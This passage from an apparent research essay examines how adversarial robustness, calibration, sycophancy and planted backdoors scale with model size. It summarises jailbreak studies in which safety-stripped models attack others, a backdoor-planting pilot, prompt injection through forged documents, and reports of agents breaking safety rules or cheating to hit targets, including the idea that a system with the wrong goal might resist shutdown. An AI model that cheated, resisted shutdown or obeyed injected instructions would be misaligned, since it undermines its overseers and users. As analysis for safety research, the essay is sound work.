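Calibration causes the opposite problem. Language models learn to predict the next token, and the usual loss is lowest when a model gives 70% probability to outcomes that happen 70% of the time. Ordinary training therefore rewards calibration, so calibration should improve with scale. Ren and colleagues found that whether it does depends on the measure. Suppose model A gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right and always reports 60% confidence, while model B gets 90% right and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of zero. The Brier score averages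 the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and B's is better (lower), at 0.09 against 0.24 for A, only because B answers more questions correctly.

Among chat models, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score but only a 20.1% correlation with calibration error. Among models without chat training, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was 2.5%. So calibration was only weakly related to ability, even though nobody was attacking the models. However, the larger agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were generally better calibrated.

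Some failures are also hard to classify as problems of either competence or motivation. The forum post *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* describes a hypothetical model that doesn't count a shooting as an injury. The model lacks competence if it doesn't know what bullets do, and its motivation is wrong if it knows what its developers want but pursues something else. But it may also understand that shootings injure people and assume that its developers care only about injuries from swords and knives, because those caused nearly all the injuries in its training data.

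The post classifies this middle case by whether the problem would get better or worse as models become more capable. It tentatively calls it a competence failure, because a more capable model is better at guessing what people want. But if people sort failures by the trend they expect, the claim that competence failures shrink with scale becomes true by definition and is no longer a prediction.

### A category for worst cases

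The second response starts from the observation that, whatever causes the failures, average performance improves with scale while performance on the worst input lags. Ordinary software best supports this view. A program has no motives and does not learn, so neither category fits it. It can serve ordinary users for years and then fail when an attacker finds an input the programmers didn't foresee. Programmers can look for such inputs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. One argument that Ren and colleagues collect is that fixing what fuzzing finds makes the program safer but not faster or easier to use. Similarly, resistance to poison doesn't make a person noticeably more intelligent.

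Software also shows that worst-case properties can improve when people work on them directly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that most attackers can no longer find a flaw that lets them take over a major operating system remotely. Cryptography has improved even more. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but its replacement, adopted in 2001, is still believed to be secure in practice. Neither improvement came from faster computers, which is roughly what we would expect if worst-case properties were a third category.

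*The Alignment Trap* (2025) extends the idea to failures of motivation. A capable system with the wrong goals would look for edge cases and loopholes, so its developers would face worst-case conditions even without an outside attacker. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and applies only to a system that already has the wrong goals.

Worst-case properties make a poor third category because "worst case" describes how a tester chooses inputs, and a list of kinds of property should not change whenever a tester changes methods. Any property can have a worst-case score. If someone searched for the one question that makes a usually truthful model repeat a myth, truthfulness would become a worst-case property too. The reverse happened with the ANLI questions, which began as an attack and became an ordinary test of ability.

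### Average or worst case as a second axis

Given that objection, it may be better to keep competence and motivation as one axis and make the choice of inputs a second. This assumes that every failure has a cause, that every test has a way of choosing inputs, and that the cause and the choice of inputs can vary independently.

| | Ordinary inputs | Worst inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | False answers, poor calibration | A fooled image classifier |
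| Motivation | Flattering the user | A refusal that fails under attack |

Several writers have described parts of this picture. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes two ways safety research differs from other AI research. Safety researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do, rather than what it can do, and limit its worst outcomes rather than improve its average. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires* (2025) defines adversarial alignment as an aligned model's ability to keep its intended objective when somebody alters the input, which is the bottom right cell of the table. The forum post about injuries describes a similar type, a generally aligned model that an adversary can make temporarily misaligned.

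Distinguishing failures by cause matters because some failures are more dangerous than others. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) describes two ways a trained system may fail in an unfamiliar situation. It may break down, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal and might even resist being shut down. More robustness is therefore not always good, since people may prefer a confused system to a capable one with the wrong goal.

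Mikulik concedes that there is no obvious way to measure the two kinds of robustness separately. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one commenter called a fooled panda classifier a pure failure of capability, and another asked why it wasn't a failure of the objective, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately. A third suggested inferring the goal that a system's behaviour seems to serve, training a new system to achieve that goal equally well, and counting the training steps. More steps would mean the original system was more competent. This might work for a game, but it would be harder for a chatbot because many different goals could explain the same conversation.

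A commenter in the same discussion gave the forecasting rule that capability failures go away with scale and alignment failures get worse. The evidence that alignment failures get worse is mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to reach a numerical target and checked whether they broke safety rules. It compared smaller and larger models within two families, and the trends went in sharply different directions. Greater capability could help a model cheat to reach its target, or help it see the harm, refuse the shortcut and admit that it had missed the target. Labeling a failure as one of motivation therefore doesn't tell a forecaster whether scale will reduce it or make it worse, and adding a second axis doesn't fix that.

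### Robustness as a relation between two parties

On the fourth view, a model is robust only relative to a particular attacker, just as a person is taller only relative to someone else. How often an attack succeeds depends on both the model and the attacker, so the success rate is a property of the pair.

The best evidence comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), in which language models tried to jailbreak one another. The researchers removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would agree to act as attackers, and paired them with 29 targets. In each of more than 600 pairings, the attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests, using four methods that imitate human persuasion and up to 25 attempts per request. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge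 and reasoning in many subjects.

More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rose almost in a straight line with their score. For targets, the rate fell gradually as their score approached that of the strongest attacker, about 0.62, and quickly once they passed it. For each target, the researchers fitted a curve of this kind:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=k\,\delta+b,\qquad \delta=\ln\frac{s_A}{1-s_A}-\ln\frac{s_T}{1-s_T}$$

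Here p is the attack success rate, and s is the benchmark score of the attacker (A) or the target (T). The capability gap δ (delta) is positive if the attacker is more capable, and the constants k and b depend on the target. In a made-up example where k is 2 and b is 0, an attacker and a target that both score 0.62 give a success rate of 50%. If a new target scores 0.80, the rate falls to 14%, but it returns to 50% if the attacker also reaches 0.80.

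Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than expected from their scores, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety tuning. Two targets facing the same attackers can thus differ in robustness because of their own properties.

There are also systems that no attacker can beat. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Its robustness doesn't depend on who the opponent is. The relational view fits contests in which both sides are fallible, as has been the case with every language model so far, but it can't be true of robustness in general.

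### Measuring the effort instead

Canale proposes measuring how each risk changes with scale, rather than asking whether alignment as a whole gets harder. The burden of a risk is the amount of some resource that a given training method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The resource could be the number of failures that testers find and developers must correct, the data or computation needed for correction, or the ability that a model loses during correction. Canale hypothesizes that burden follows a power law in model size, with a separate exponent α for each risk. The 0.60 for adversarially trained spam classifiers was one such exponent. If the resources available for safety grow in proportion to model size, scaling helps when α is below 1, and what Canale calls alignment debt builds up when α is above 1.

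Canale then ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, giving every size the same kind of corrective training. All test questions had two possible answers. The target was at most 10% for false answers, 5% for risky answers about the model's own dispositions (such as wanting power), and 55% for answers that a described person would like to hear. Canale also planted a backdoor in models of up to 14 billion parameters, whose trigger was allowed to work at most 10% of the time after training.

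| Risk | Failure rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent α (interval) | Computation for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | 0.9 times |
| Risky dispositions | 37% to 48% at all sizes | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | 3.0 times |
| Sycophancy | 61% to 96% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | 7.8 times |
| Backdoor, trigger known | Nearly 100% at all sizes | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | 10 times |
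| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Nearly 100% at all sizes | No estimate | No estimate |

By Canale's rule, scaling helps with the first two risks. The rest are undetermined, either because their intervals extend past 1 or because no estimate exists. Two additional runs on the largest model lowered the sycophancy exponent to 0.83, but the effect of scaling on sycophancy is still undetermined.

The failure rates and the exponents followed different patterns. Untrained models became much more sycophantic with size, but the largest needed only 128 to 256 examples to meet the target in each of the two additional runs. A problem that grows with scale can therefore take few examples to correct. The distinction between competence and motivation also explained little here. Correcting false answers lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and correcting dispositions lowered the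 rate of false answers by 14. Correcting sycophancy barely changed either. Some of this transfer may come from practice with two-choice questions.

The exponent of −0.05 overstates the advantage of scale, because large models started close to the target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own failure rate, the exponent was 0.57 (interval 0.10 to 1.00), compared with 0.09 for the original target measured in the same way. The exponents for false answers and dispositions also rose towards 1 among the largest models, so the advantage of scale may be running out at those sizes.

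Canale also proves that when a total combines risks with different exponents, extrapolating from small models is misleading. Suppose the total effort is 100·N^0.5 + N^1.2, where N is model size relative to the smallest model. The second risk makes up 1% of the effort at size 1. A power law fitted to sizes 1 and 10 has an exponent of 0.52 and predicts an effort of about 3,600 at size 1,000. The actual effort is about 7,100, and more than half of it comes from the second risk.

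My main doubt about this approach is that it gives no result where worst cases matter most. An exponent exists only if models reach the target, and Canale could not estimate one for a backdoor with an unknown trigger or for an attack that differed from the one in training. Dropping competence and motivation from those experiments would lose little, but the difference between failures the defender could and couldn't train on was essential.

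### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Two categories | Third category | Second axis | Relation | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image misclassification | Competence that ordinary training ignores | Worst-case | Worst-case competence | Depends on the attacker and the allowed change | No exponent, and a floor may put some targets out of reach |
| Refusal under attack | Motivation if the model recognises the harm, otherwise competence | Worst-case | Worst-case motivation if it recognises the harm | Depends on the capability gap | 0.60 for spam classifiers, a rough stand-in, against a known attack |
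| Obeying injected text | Unclear unless the model can tell who gave the instruction | Worst-case | Worst-case, cause unclear | Depends on who can write what the model reads | Not measured |
| Calibration | Competence | Competence | Average-case competence | Does not apply without an opponent | Not measured |
| Truthfulness | Competence | Competence | Average-case competence | Applies only if someone picks questions to mislead | −0.05 |
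| Planted backdoor | Motivation | Worst-case | Worst-case motivation | Depends on who knows the trigger | 1.01 if the defender knows the trigger, otherwise no estimate |
| Software security | Neither fits | Worst-case | Worst-case, with no place on the other axis | Depends on the attacker's skill and money | Not measured |

The first three columns match on calibration and truthfulness, so those two cases alone can't show which is right. The backdoor is more useful because it is grouped with sycophancy under two categories, but with image attacks and jailbreaks under three. In Canale's experiments, ordinary corrective training reduced sycophancy, but the backdoor behaved like an attack the defender had not seen. That favours the third category or the second axis, though one planted trigger is weak evidence.

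### Would a capable enough model protect itself?

Some people expect the problem to disappear once models are capable enough to notice and resist attacks. Ren and colleagues record a strong version of this view, that any system fooled by tiny changes to an image would not be a true superintelligence. This is true by definition, so it does not help predict which real system will be the first to qualify as one.

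Panfilov and colleagues offer better evidence. If an attack's success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, an attacker whose capability stays fixed will eventually fall behind. The researchers assign a human attacker a score of 0.898 on MMLU-Pro and forecast that people will have steadily less success at jailbreaking as models improve. However, most of their targets had been trained for safety, and newer models usually have both higher scores and better safety training. The researchers say that computation spent on safety would be a better measure of defence, but developers don't publish it. The trend may therefore be due to growing investment in safety as much as to the models' growing capability.

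They also cite Ren and colleagues as finding that jailbreaks succeed less often against more capable models, which seems backwards. Ren and colleagues scored the share of attacks that failed, so their negative correlations mean that attacks succeeded slightly more often against more capable models.

*aiXamine* (2026) found that safety stopped improving consistently at around 4 billion parameters, and that training after the initial training on text mattered more than scale. For example, distillation trains a model on another model's outputs. Distilling the reasoning model R1 into a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model caused the Qwen model's adversarial robustness to collapse, while another distillation method improved robustness at the same model size.

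Knowledge gives some protection. In the label-flipping tests by Zhang and colleagues, a model with 0.5 billion parameters already knew how to judge whether a text was positive but had to learn a safety task from the prompt, and it lost accuracy 18 times as fast on the safety task. A more capable model knows more, so it can safely ignore more misleading inputs. But this helps only if the answer doesn't depend on the input. An agent that reads a forged invoice can't tell from general knowledge whether its user owes the money.

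Recognising an attack is also not enough, because the model must then resist it. Suppose a large model identifies 95 of 100 planted instructions when asked about them, but still obeys 30 of them while working. At least 25 of those failures are not due to an inability to recognise the attack. Self-protection would look much more plausible if the number of instructions the model obeys fell in step with the number it misses.

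The most useful test would compare several sizes of one model family, trained identically, against both a fixed attacker and an attacker as capable as the model it targets. If attack success falls with size in both cases, capability does protect models. If it falls only against the fixed attacker, larger models are resisting only attackers that haven't improved with them. If new attacks that need few resources worked as well on the largest model as on the smallest, that would be strong evidence against the claim that capability protects models. Panfilov and colleagues tested only persuasion in ordinary language, not searches for strange strings of tokens.

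In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave subjective guesses of a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never do. It set a low bar for "solved", which only meant that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. Still, even people who stress the problem thought it more likely than not that it would be solved.

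### Which accounts make different forecasts

Under the two-category account, robustness should improve steadily with size once training rewards it, whereas under the third-category account it should keep lagging. Adversarially trained image classifiers fit the third-category account better, while text classifiers facing a known attack fit the two-category account.

The relational account makes the sharpest distinct prediction, that attack success stays about constant if attacker and target improve together. Neither category implies this. Canale's exponents can also be tested. With an exponent of 0.48, correcting risky dispositions in a model ten times larger should take about three times the computation with the same method. If it takes fifteen times as much, the exponent is wrong at that size.

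Adding a second axis mostly renames the third category, since both lead us to expect weak performance on the worst inputs. It would give us a new prediction only if scale affected worst-case competence and worst-case motivation differently, for instance if larger models stopped misreading altered images but kept complying with jailbreaks. Until someone measures that difference, the axis is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a model that recognises a harmful request and answers it anyway needs a different fix from one that can't tell the request is harmful.
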